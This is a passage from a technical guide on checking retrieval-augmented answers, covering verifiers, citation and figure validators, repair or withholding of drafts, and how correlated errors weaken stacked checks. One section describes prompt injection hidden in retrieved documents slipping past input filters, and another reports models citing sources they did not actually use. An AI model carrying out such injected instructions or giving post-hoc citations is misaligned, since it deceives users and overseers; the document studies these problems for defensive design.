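The 37% relative reduction reported at 30% coverage is measured against averaging. The advantage nearly disappears at 50% coverage and reverses slightly at 70%. Four of the five conditions call for abstention, so risk has to rise as the system answers more. Even at 30% coverage, about one in six answers lacked support, which is far too many for building regulations.

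### Why the ranking reversed on HaluBench

On HaluBench, a set of answers labelled safe or unsafe, GPT-4o detected unsafe answers much better than SURE-RAG. Its F1 was 0.7389, compared with 0.3343 for SURE-RAG and 0.4863 for the best method that simply pooled passage scores.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that checking sufficiency and detecting natural hallucinations are different tasks. A sufficiency check tests whether the passages establish a short answer, whereas a hallucination detector must find anything unsupported in text that a model wrote on its own, which is often longer than a short answer. If the stair assistant gives the correct 1100 mm and adds that inspectors tolerate 1050 mm, the passages are sufficient for the width, but the claim about inspectors is still a hallucination.

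Training on artificial errors may also explain part of the reversal. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a detector separately for each of several benchmarks. It reached an F1 of 0.996 on hallucinations that a model had produced on request, but only 0.66 to 0.67 on two sets of natural ones. Errors produced on request tend to follow patterns that a detector can learn. SURE-RAG learned from removed passages and altered answers, which may look quite different from natural errors.

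The HaluBench result can't show how much each explanation contributes, because the benchmark also differs in its topics and labels. In either case, a team should test a verifier on mistakes its own system has made.

### Choosing a verifier

Small entailment models take little compute but handle paraphrase badly. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, a DeBERTa entailment model that judged each pair of claim and evidence separately found only 64% of the errors in RAGTruth, a set of RAG answers in which people marked the unsupported text. Arranging its judgments in a graph of claims and evidence raised this to 92.7%, compared with 91.5% for a language-model judge, and produced a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, though, the graph flagged 92% of the correct ones and 96% of the hallucinated ones. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of clinical trial summaries, entailment scores had essentially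 no correlation with the unsupported claims that human reviewers found. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that entailment models often reject short answers that do follow from the reasoning behind them.

Specialised checkers do better. Some are language models fine-tuned to spot unsupported claims, while newer "decision models" return a choice and a probability without writing any text. LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of human-labelled claims from 11 datasets, ranks verifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they keep and the share of unsupported claims they catch. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best published score in November 2026 was 79.45%, from the decision model nimble-v4-max. Hobbs and Hinson's own product, which combines three models, scored 79.51%, with an uncertainty of about a point either way, so the two are effectively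 tied.

Verifiers with similar balanced accuracy can differ widely in how often they accept unsupported claims. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared the decision model Jev with GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims. Jev's balanced accuracy was 73.3% and Astra's was 73.8%, but Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, while Astra accepted only 14.1%. Jev cost about 5 cents per 1,000 claims, and Astra cost $8.93, 187 times as much.

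The published figures imply that Astra also rejected more of the supported claims, about 27% compared with 18% for Jev. In this sample, using Astra instead of Jev stops 18 more unsupported claims and loses 25 more supported ones, so Astra is better if L is above about 1.4, ignoring price. But 40% of these claims were unsupported, and a good RAG system might produce far fewer. If only 5% were unsupported and the error rates stayed the same, L would have to be above about 18.

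A cheaper arrangement sends a claim to Astra only when Jev's confidence is low. It matched Astra's balanced accuracy for $2.92 per 1,000 claims but accepted 19.2% of the unsupported ones. Sending the same share of claims to Astra at random gave about the same balanced accuracy, so Jev's confidence was not a useful guide to which claims to send.

Language-model judges are also easy to set up because they need no training. Seo and colleagues found that adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved 11 of the 12 models they tested. They also found that about 16% of their benchmark examples were ambiguous or mislabelled. After they corrected or removed these, the specialised checker MiniCheck dropped from second place to fifth, so small leaderboard differences are weak grounds for choosing a verifier.

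Every type performs worse on long passages. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues tested a fine-tuned detector and a language-model judge on texts of different lengths. Between medium-length texts and those of over 5,000 characters, the detector's F1 fell from 0.702 to 0.504, and the judge's fell from 0.722 to 0.621.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Cost | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small entailment model | Poor on paraphrase, better when its judgments form a graph | Very low | A score for each claim and passage |
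| Specialised checker | Among the best on LLM-AggreFact | About 5 cents per 1,000 claims for Jev | Usually a score, sometimes highlighted words |
| Language-model judge | Similar overall, and often stricter | About $9 per 1,000 claims for GPT-6 Astra | Can cite the evidence for each verdict |

Requiring a judge to cite evidence can also make it more accurate. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and had the judge cite one for each error it reported, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while recall fell by only half a percentage point.

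### Repairing the draft or withholding it

When some claims fail verification, the system can delete them, replace them with source text or rewrite them. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared these options on 916 answers that a detector had flagged. One draft said that a woman was arrested on 26 March and could face 15 years in prison, but the source mentioned only the possible prison term. Deletion removed both claims, while rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

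Deletion lowered the share of answers that the main judge labeled hallucinatory by 39 percentage points but kept only 64% of the text. Rewriting lowered it by 28 points and kept 80%. But the kept text isn't necessarily useful. For example, the option that uses source text replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence about its menu. A system can always improve its hallucination score by deleting more, and Mulakkayala and colleagues did not measure whether readers preferred any of the results.

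Their verifier also flagged many supported claims. It caught 86% of the unsupported claims, but only 40% of the claims it flagged were unsupported according to the human labels. The system edited 83.5% of the 176 flagged answers that people had marked as clean. This problem is worse for long answers. Suppose a checker keeps 82% of supported claims, about the average for GauntletScore, and its errors are independent. An answer with ten supported claims then has only a 14% chance of passing untouched.

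Deleting a claim by mistake can make a correct answer misleading. If the draft gives 1100 mm and then says that an earlier application may fall under the older text, deleting the second statement removes a condition the architect needs. It would be safer to withhold or recheck the answer whenever a claim that fails verification qualifies another claim. Rewrites also need checking. Mulakkayala and colleagues rejected any rewrite that introduced a number, date or name absent from the source, and then ran the verifier again.

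The system can instead send the verifier's feedback to the model and ask for a revision, but whether this helps depends on how accurate the feedback is. On a set of questions where 77% of the original answers were correct, Kumar and colleagues found that feedback from a verifier without access to the source lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. When the verifier had the source, feedback from Gemini 2.5 Flash made no clear difference, while feedback from Claude Haiku 4.5 raised accuracy by 15.7 points.

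### False passages and a separate search

A verifier that checks answers only against the retrieved passages can't detect that the trade article is outdated, and a better verifier will confirm the article's "900 mm" more reliably. Benchmarks such as LLM-AggreFact score verifiers on whether they correctly judge if the supplied text supports a claim, so a high score doesn't show that a verifier protects against false passages.

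Setiawan's NLI check compared the passages with the model's own memory, which was often wrong. A separate search can look for evidence that the first search missed. In the stair example, it might find paragraph 3.63, which contradicts the draft. The query should specify the minimum width of a common stair but leave out the draft's figure of 900 mm, since including it could bring back more old articles that give the same figure. Copies of one article should also count as a single source. GauntletScore applies this rule to evidence with a shared origin. It also normally searches the web, but Hobbs and Hinson switched the search off for the benchmark, so its score doesn't show how well the search works.

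Searching again costs more than reading the passages already retrieved. *VEX-Bench* (2026) estimates that an AI agent spends 17 to 18 US cents checking a news-style article written by one of two leading models, about two-thirds of it on web searches. More evidence can also bring more false alarms. In *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests verifiers of academic citations, models given a lookup tool caught more fabrications but also wrongly flagged more genuine citations, at 2.2 to 4.4 times the cost.

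A team could limit both problems by running a separate search only for claims that would do serious harm if wrong, such as a stair width. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* warns that open web searches often return evidence from the wrong period. Running the same query on the same index would probably return the trade article again. For the stair assistant, the second search should go to the government's current documents and use the date of the architect's application.

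## Validating citations, figures and format before release

After verification, a validator checks the finished text. Its fixed rules run in ordinary code, so they take little compute, give the same result every time, and let a developer see exactly why an answer failed. But passing a rule shows only that the answer meets one narrow condition. The table lists five common rules and bad answers to the architect's question that would still pass.

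| Rule | What a pass establishes | A bad answer that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| The cited document exists and the search returned it | The model had access to the document | "1100 mm", citing a retrieved paragraph about fire doors |
| Quotations match word for word | The source contains those words | An exact quotation from the outdated trade article |
| Figures, units and dates appear in the source | The source contains that figure | "900 mm", citing Approved Document K, which gives that width for a different stair |
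| The subject, period and edition match the question | The source covers the right kind of stair at the right time | "1100 mm between handrails", which misreads the right paragraph |
| The output has the required structure | Every field is present and has the right type | Any false answer with every field filled in |

### A worked example: Bidirectional RAG

Chinthala (2025), in *Bidirectional RAG*, describes a system that writes its own good answers back into the corpus so that later searches can find them. An acceptance layer decides which answers to add. It doesn't control what users see, but a designer could use the same three scores for that purpose:

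- Grounding is the average, over all sentences, of the highest entailment probability that any retrieved document gives the sentence. It must be at least 0.65.
- Attribution is the share of cited documents that the search returned. The paper gives no pass mark for it.
- Novelty is 1 minus the answer's similarity to the closest document in the corpus. It must be at least 0.10, which keeps out near-duplicates.

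The attribution score covers only the first rule in the table. It checks whether the cited identifiers were among the search results, so an answer that gives a stair width but cites a retrieved paragraph about fire doors scores a perfect 1.

Because the grounding score is an average over sentences, an answer can pass with an unsupported sentence in it. If nine sentences score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the average is 0.86, well above the 0.65 threshold. Even if three of the ten score 0.05, the average is 0.68 and the answer passes. Requiring every sentence to reach 0.65 would prevent this, but a single mistake by the entailment model would then block a good answer.

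A wrong citation can also pass both scores. Suppose a sentence cites the second document, but only the first supports it. The sentence passes on grounding because the first document supports it, and on attribution because the search returned the second. Scoring each sentence against the document it cites would catch this error.

The novelty rule could block updated answers when regulations change. If the corpus already contains an answer giving 900 mm, the system might reject an otherwise identical answer giving 1100 mm as a duplicate.

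In Chinthala's experiments, the layer added 140 documents to the corpus, compared with 500 when the system added every answer. The search found something relevant for 41% of questions, up from 20%. Citation F1 fell from 58% to 33%, and to 17% when the system added every answer. Chinthala didn't measure how many of the added answers were wrong, so the results don't show that this kind of write-back is safe.

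### Checking citations and quotations

An existence check should compare the title and date as well as the identifier. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of a generated citation to "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The case at that location in the US law reports is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, so a rule that looked up only "995 F.2d 348" would pass the citation.

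A correctly formatted citation is no evidence that its source exists. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), invented references are usually well formatted and fit their context, and several expert reviewers have missed them in conference papers. Checking that a source exists is easy in a RAG system with a closed corpus, because the code has a list of every document the search returned. It is harder for a tool that can cite any part of the law, since a case missing from one database may be in another.

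Word-for-word matching is similarly simple if the system has the source text. Liu and colleagues planted misquotations by swapping one or two words for synonyms, and an agent based on GPT-5 found 95.2% of them, whereas a string comparison would find them all. The code should ignore differences in spacing, line breaks and quotation marks, but it shouldn't accept other near matches, because a single "not" can reverse a rule. An exact quotation can still mislead by stopping too early. For example, the opening sentence of paragraph 3.63 would pass, although the 1100 mm figure comes later.

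The same agent found 84.4% of the planted errors overall but only 52.8% of the wrong page references, partly because it lacked access to page numbers. Its overall F1 was 55.0%, which implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. It also averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but its results still suggest using a fixed rule for any check that one can settle.

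### When a real source does not support the claim

Legal research tools can still give wrong answers after they stop inventing sources. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial tools that use retrieval on over 200 legal questions. Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *AI on Trial*, reports incorrect information in more than 17% of answers from Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, and hallucinations in more than 34% of those from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. GPT-4 without such a tool hallucinated 43% of the time, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

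These figures are now mainly of historical interest. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that the study appears to cover older versions of the products.

Newer evidence shows that models still invent citations and cite sources that don't support their claims. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Nobody knows how many filings used AI without such errors, so the tracker can't be used to calculate an error rate.

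Citations that don't support the claims they're attached to are harder to count. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and LexisNexis assistants often cite cases that don't support the stated principle. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, a federal court in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author had taken propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

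Replacing the existence rule with a model that judges whether a source supports a claim helps only partly. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that even frontier models tend to match a case to a claim by topic. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) adds that support depends on jurisdiction, date and the status of the source. A rule can check some of these if the corpus records them, as the stair assistant can check an edition.

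### Whether the model used the source it cites

A cited document can support a claim even if the model didn't use it to write the claim. The model might remember a figure from training, such as a width of 1100 mm, write it down, and then look for a passage that agrees. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They consider a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also influenced what the model wrote.

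In one experiment, researchers took short phrases from answers by Command R+, a model trained for RAG, added them to other passages, and asked the same questions again. The model cited the altered passage 57% of the time when it was a relevant passage the model had previously ignored, and 12% of the time when it was a random one.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a small Qwen model. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary. Citations moved this way for 9–15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based datasets and 2.9% on a set of web texts. Three search agents trained from the same model with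 rewards for correct answers did no better.

Khan and Bhuyan also checked what the model cited when they planted nothing. This comparison mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited 79–90% of these after planting, but it had cited all of them beforehand. Wallat and colleagues' figure of 55% for a similar test may therefore be too high. In some of the other cases, the model could have cited a passage containing the planted words simply because it was instructed to answer from the passages.

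A correct citation is useful to the architect even if it is unfaithful, because paragraph 3.63 still confirms the width. But a model relying on memory could keep giving the old width after the rule changes. A team can test for this before release by changing 1100 to 1250 in a test copy of the paragraph and checking whether the answer changes too.

A model can also find a passage but not use it. In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu (2026) increased the unrelated text around a company's risk disclosure from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. The models could still retrieve the disclosure accurately, but it no longer detectably influenced their investment judgments. Restating it next to the decision restored its influence. A quotation rule would miss this failure, since a model could quote a condition exactly and then ignore it.

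### Checking figures, units and dates

A figure should appear in the passage the answer cites, because a long document contains so many numbers that a wrong one may appear somewhere by chance. Tesseract Academy's *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026) tested this on 1,617 answers to questions about company filings, 31.2% of which human reviewers had marked wrong. Flagging answers whose figure was absent from the evidence page caught 57.4% of the errors, while searching the whole filing caught only 3.6%. The median filing contained 1,270 different numbers, compared with 69 on the evidence page.

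The benchmark supplied the evidence page in this test. A live system has only the page the model cites, which might be the wrong one, so the rule could catch fewer errors.

The rule also flagged many correct answers. Withholding everything it flagged would raise accuracy from 68.8% to 78.0% but reduce coverage to 60.5%. Many correct figures, such as averages, are calculated and don't appear on any page. Tesseract Academy tried excusing figures that simple arithmetic could produce from the cited numbers, but this excused 629 of 638 flagged answers, nearly half of them wrong. Having the model state its calculation and letting code run it works better. The stated arithmetic was incorrect in only 1.4% of answers, but 91% of those answers were wrong.

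The code needs to convert units before comparing figures, so that 1.1 m matches 1100 mm. Sometimes it also needs a date to determine the unit. For example, US reports filed by large investment managers on their shareholdings give values in thousands of dollars before 3 January 2023 and in dollars from then on.

The data behind a validator can contain errors too. Tesseract Academy located 187 of the benchmark's evidence pages in the original files, and the benchmark's page number was off by one for all of them. A validator that used those numbers would have checked the wrong page every time.

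### The right figure for the wrong subject

A figure can match its source exactly and still be the wrong answer to the question asked. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra how many shares of a company the Point72 group of investment firms held. The model answered 256, which was the number held by one firm in the group, while the group as a whole held 2,854,645.

One study tested three models on 540 questions about company filings and checked separately whether each figure matched its source and whether it described what the answer said it did. Claude Opus 5.5's figures matched the source 99.0% of the time, but 6.2% of all its figures matched the source and described the wrong thing. The corresponding rates were 98.8% and 5.3% for GPT-6 Astra, and 95.2% and 14.9% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On questions about group totals, fewer than half of each model's figures described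 the right thing. The figures that matched but described the wrong thing include results of correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, so not all of them are mislabelled numbers.

Ben Faircloth of the AI company Seekr tested two models on 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements, and the test shows how similar records cause such errors (Sugue, 2026, *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*).

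| What the model received | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0% correct | 92.5% correct |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Results of a search across all statements | 37.1% of answered questions | 30.4% of answered questions |

Most of the loss in the last row came from searches that selected the wrong record. The drop between the first two rows occurred after the model had the right record, and Seekr traced it to answers that relied on a similar one. That drop was a net loss of only eight questions for Llama and four for Qwen. Both models are old, and a vendor's test on one kind of document doesn't give a general error rate.

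Which rule would catch the error depends on what the model cites. Suppose the question is about 2023 and the model takes its figure from the 2022 statement:

- If it cites the 2022 statement, the document exists and contains the figure. Only a rule that compares the statement's year with the year in the question would fail the answer.
- If it cites the 2023 statement, the year is right, but the figure should be missing from the cited text. A rule that searches only that text would catch the error.

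A number check that accepts a match in any retrieved passage would miss both. The second case is harder if the 2023 statement lists the previous year's figures alongside its own. The code then has to identify which column the figure came from, so the software that prepares the documents should keep row and column labels with every number, as Zhu and colleagues did.

Mansouri, Saad and colleagues (2026) point out in *FinRank* that even a numerically correct answer can rest on the wrong evidence. For example, a system might use a figure from the wrong year that happens to match the right one, and the mistake would show only when the two figures differed.

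Rules that compare subjects and periods are hard to write well. Zhu and colleagues found 18 kinds of fault in their scoring code, such as mishandled descriptions of periods. Fixing them raised Claude's pass rate for describing the right thing from 70.8% to 93.8% without any change to its answers. A live validator with the same faults would have wrongly rejected most of the answers that account for that difference.

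### Checking the structure

A structure rule is most useful when it gives the other rules something to compare. The stair assistant's output could have separate fields for the width, its unit, the points it is measured between, the type of stair, the cited paragraph, the paragraph's edition and the application date. An answer of "900 mm" would then fail if it didn't specify whether the width was measured between walls or handrails. If the application date were missing, the assistant would ask the architect for it. Code should fill in the edition from the document register, because the model might guess it.

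Strict formats can reduce coverage. Khan and Bhuyan told their models to end every sentence with exactly one citation. The basic Qwen model broke this rule in 10% of its answers to ordinary web-search questions and 30% of its answers on the web texts, where answers were longer. The researchers discarded these answers entirely, because keeping only the compliant sentences would have left it unclear which citation belonged to which claim. Discarding answers suits an experiment, but a working system could ask the model to try again first.

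### Repairing, deleting or withholding

The choices after a failed rule are similar to those after a failed verification.

| Response | Suitable when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | The correction is certain, as with a misspelt document title | It can remove the only sign of a deeper error |
| Delete the sentence | It is a side remark that nothing else depends on | The reader may lose a necessary condition |
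| Withhold the answer | The main figure, its subject or its edition fails | The rule may have raised a false alarm |

Repairing a citation can attach a real source to a wrong answer. Suppose the assistant wrongly gives 900 mm from memory and cites a paragraph that doesn't exist. If the repair step searches for a passage containing "900 mm", it may find Approved Document K or the trade article. A check for figures will then pass the answer because the cited passage contains the same number. Wallat and colleagues regard citations added after the answer as unfaithful by design. It is safer to discard the draft, answer again from the retrieved passages and keep a record of the first failure, since repair can also hide faults from the people who maintain the system.

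The assistant could delete the claim that inspectors tolerate 1050 mm, because the rest of the answer doesn't depend on it. If the failed sentence gives the width itself, deleting it leaves nothing useful, so the assistant should withhold the answer or show paragraph 3.63 without a conclusion.

Whether to withhold a flagged answer depends on how often the rule's warnings are right. If a share q of the flagged answers are wrong and abstaining has no penalty of its own, withholding them is worthwhile when L, the penalty for a wrong answer, exceeds (1 − q)/q. For Tesseract Academy's arithmetic rule, q was 0.91, so L has to exceed only about 0.1, and automatic blocking makes sense. For figures missing from the evidence page, q was 0.455, so L has to exceed about 1.2. Among answers from one model setup that was wrong only 11% of the time, q fell to 0.21, which raises the threshold to about 3.8.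 As a system improves, it may therefore become better to send these answers to a reviewer than to block them.

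## How much protection several layers give when their errors overlap

A team that has measured each layer separately still doesn't know how well the layers work together. Suppose a verifier misses 30% of bad drafts and a second check also misses 30%. Together they could miss anywhere from none of the bad drafts, if they never miss the same one, to 30%, the same as the verifier alone, if they miss exactly the same ones.

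### Multiplying miss rates

The usual estimate lies between these extremes and assumes that the layers' errors are independent. For two layers, this means the second is equally likely to miss a bad draft whether or not the first missed it. Their miss rates then multiply, so two layers that each miss 30% of bad drafts together let 9% through. Three such layers let through 2.7%, and five let through about 0.24%.

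Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply this rule to prompt injection, which uses text written to override a system's instructions. They assume, for illustration, that the model refuses 60% of the attacks that users type in, an input filter catches 70%, and an output filter catches 50%. The share that gets through is then 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%.

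The rule helps only if each layer can detect the problem. When the attack is hidden in a retrieved document, the input filter never processes it, so adding that filter lowers the attack's success rate only from 80% to 76%. Darapaneni and colleagues also warn that layers built from the same family of models tend to fail together, as do layers with a weakness in the same language. For example, if an input filter can't parse Telugu written in Latin letters, the output filter probably can't either.

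### Why later layers catch less

Errors can overlap even when no layer influences another, because some bad drafts are harder to catch. Suppose the stair assistant produces 100 wrong drafts. Half contain an obvious mistake, and a typical check accepts 10% of those. The other half rely on a plausible but misleading passage, and the check accepts 50% of those. Overall, it accepts 30%.

The first check lets through 5 drafts with obvious slips and 25 of the harder ones. This remaining set is much more difficult, so the second check accepts about 13 of the 30, or 43%. A third accepts about 6 of those 13, or 48%. Multiplying the average miss rate would predict 9 drafts left after two checks and about 3 after three.

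Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, turns this effect into a general theory. It covers gates, which are layers that only accept or reject a draft, in a system that releases an answer only if every gate accepts it. If p is the share of drafts that are correct and m is the share of wrong drafts that pass every gate, then:

reliability = p / (p + (1 − p) × m)

Reliability here is the share of released answers that are correct, or 1 minus risk. The formula assumes for now that gates never reject a correct draft. It also assumes that no gate changes the draft or the inputs to later gates.

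Each wrong draft has its own probability α of passing a gate, so it passes k gates with probability α^k. The share of wrong drafts that pass all k gates, m, is the average of α^k over all wrong drafts. This is the multiplication rule when α is the same for every draft, but when α varies, more errors get through than the rule gives, because the average of α^k is larger than the average α raised to the power k.

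In Han's main example, half the drafts are correct, α averages 0.3, and two gates' verdicts on the same wrong draft have a correlation of 0.3. A correlation of 0 would mean the verdicts are independent, and 1 would mean they always agree. If a wrong draft passes one gate, its chance of passing the second is 0.3 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.3), or 51%.

For the later gates, Han assumes that α follows a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. The table shows the formula's results for 1,000 drafts, 500 of them wrong.

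| Number of gates | Chance that a wrong draft passes the last gate, having passed the others | Wrong drafts left | Reliability | Reliability if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 150 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 51% | 77 | 86.7% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 62% | 48 | 91.3% | 97.4% |
| 5 | 74% | 25 | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 86% | 9 | 98.2% | 99.9994% |

With five gates, a team that assumed independence would expect about one released answer in 400 to be wrong, but the true figure is about one in 21. With ten gates, the team would underestimate the error rate by a factor of about 3,000. The first row is the same whether or not the errors are independent, so testing a single verifier would not reveal the problem.

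Han has tested this theory only on synthetic data. In one test, Han fitted the model to simulated verdicts and predicted 95.4% reliability at five gates, against a true value of 95.3%. That shows the method can recover a pattern of the kind it assumes, but not that real verifiers follow this pattern. The theory also treats the gates as interchangeable, which suits repeated calls to one verifier better than a mix of different checks. But the basic effect occurs whenever some errors are harder to catch than others, so it doesn't depend on the beta distribution.

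### The limit set by errors that no gate catches

In the table, reliability keeps rising, however slowly. If some errors pass every gate, it can't rise beyond a fixed limit. As the number of gates grows, all the catchable errors disappear and m falls to u, the share of wrong drafts that no gate can catch. Reliability therefore can't exceed:

p / (p + (1 − p) × u)

Suppose 90% of drafts are correct and a tenth of the errors can't be detected by any gate. Of 1,000 drafts, 900 are correct and 10 contain undetectable errors, so reliability can't exceed 900/910, or 98.9%. Adding more gates of the same kind wouldn't raise this limit.

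For the stair assistant, the outdated trade article could produce such errors, since every verifier that reads only the article will confirm the width it gives. Checking the article's date exposes the error, which lowers u and raises the limit. In this example, halving u to 5% would raise the limit to about 99.4%.

Improving the model that writes the drafts also raises the limit, unless its remaining errors become harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that they often do. One verifier, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from a small Llama model but only 17% of those from a stronger Qwen model. The verifier and the stronger model share a developer, which might explain part of that drop, but nearly all the verifiers tested showed the same pattern. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while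 strong ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

These two effects can nearly cancel out. If a better model raises the share of correct drafts from 80% to 90% but the invisible share of errors doubles from 10% to 20%, the limit rises only from 97.6% to 97.8%. A team that upgrades its model should therefore retest its verifier on the new model's mistakes.

### How false rejections add up

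Real gates also reject some good drafts. If five gates each reject 5% of good drafts independently, about 77% (0.95^5) pass all five. With ten gates, about 60% pass. Overlap reduces this loss. If all five gates reject the same 5%, the system still releases 95% of good drafts.

Whether another gate is worthwhile depends on how many wrong drafts it stops for each good draft it rejects. The next table uses the wrong drafts from Han's main example and assumes that each gate independently rejects 5% of the good drafts that reach it. The last column shows how large L, the penalty for a wrong answer, must be to justify the gate if abstaining has no penalty of its own.

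| Gate | Wrong drafts stopped | Good drafts stopped | Worth adding if L is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 350 | 25 | 0.07 |
| Second | 74 | 24 | 0.3 |
| Third | 29 | 23 | 0.8 |
| Fourth | 15 | 21 | 1.5 |
| Fifth | 8.5 | 20 | 2.4 |
| Tenth | 1.5 | 16 | 10 |

A team with L = 1 should stop at three gates, but with L = 4 a fifth gate is still worth adding. In either case, a tenth gate would mostly remove good answers.

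Adding gates can make the released answers less reliable once the remaining wrong drafts pass the next gate more often than the remaining good ones. In Han's example, gates accept 30% of wrong drafts and 67% of good ones on average, but both rates vary from draft to draft. The fifth gate passes 75.0% of the remaining good drafts and 74.2% of the wrong ones, while the sixth passes 76.5% of the good and 77.7% of the wrong. Reliability therefore peaks at 78.7% with five gates and falls to 62.3% with twenty.

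Few teams would add that many gates, because only 18% of good drafts pass the first five in this example. With the 5% rejection rate in the table, reliability would keep rising until the 31st gate. The loss of good answers will usually be the reason to stop adding gates, well before reliability starts to fall.

### Evidence that models make the same mistakes

Software engineers studied overlapping errors long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote on their outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor, and Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million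 test cases in 1984.

Six of the programs never failed, and the other 21 each succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed. The students' backgrounds didn't explain the overlap, since the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined involved programs from both universities.

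*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced the joint failures to two causes. Sometimes programmers made the same logical mistake, such as comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases. Other times they made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs. The second cause matters for RAG systems because two verifiers with different weaknesses can both fail on a question that is hard for each.

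Knight and Leveson tested only one small application. They concluded that using separate versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of AI model, agent software and programming language, and showed that producing many versions is now cheap, though those versions aren't necessarily independent.

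Language models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company overlapped more, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. When some models graded others, the graders tended to overrate models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too.

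That study measured how often models give the same wrong answer, which isn't the same as how often two verifiers accept the same bad draft. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested something closer to verification. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

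9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

On the three entailment datasets, the best single model roughly matched or beat the panel's majority vote. On one, it scored 84.2% and the panel scored 77.7%. When all nine models agreed on a label in the main test, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

These figures probably overstate the overlap on clear-cut questions, because people disagree on many of the test items. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth 2.7 votes, which is better but still far from nine. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the leading ones, but Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy suggests that better models' errors won't necessarily overlap less.

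A model seems to be particularly poor at catching its own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models on questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. To test whether models accept their own errors more readily than those of other models, the researchers had each one judge wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. For every model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher when the answer was its own, by a factor of between 2.32 and 8.53. For example, a model that accepted 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept about 78% of its own at the lower ratio and 93% at the higher one.

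Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the question again didn't make the check independent. In 79.0% of cases where the original answer was wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. These models may be worse at reading medical images than at reading text, so the exact rates won't carry over to a building regulations assistant. But even there, a model's second answer may not be separate evidence for its first.

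### Why comparing layers in pairs isn't enough

A team might try to measure overlap by counting how often each pair of layers misses the same drafts. This can be misleading with three or more layers. Suppose each of three layers misses 30 of 100 bad drafts, and each pair has 10 misses in common:

- If the same 10 drafts account for the overlap in every pair, those 10 get past all three layers.
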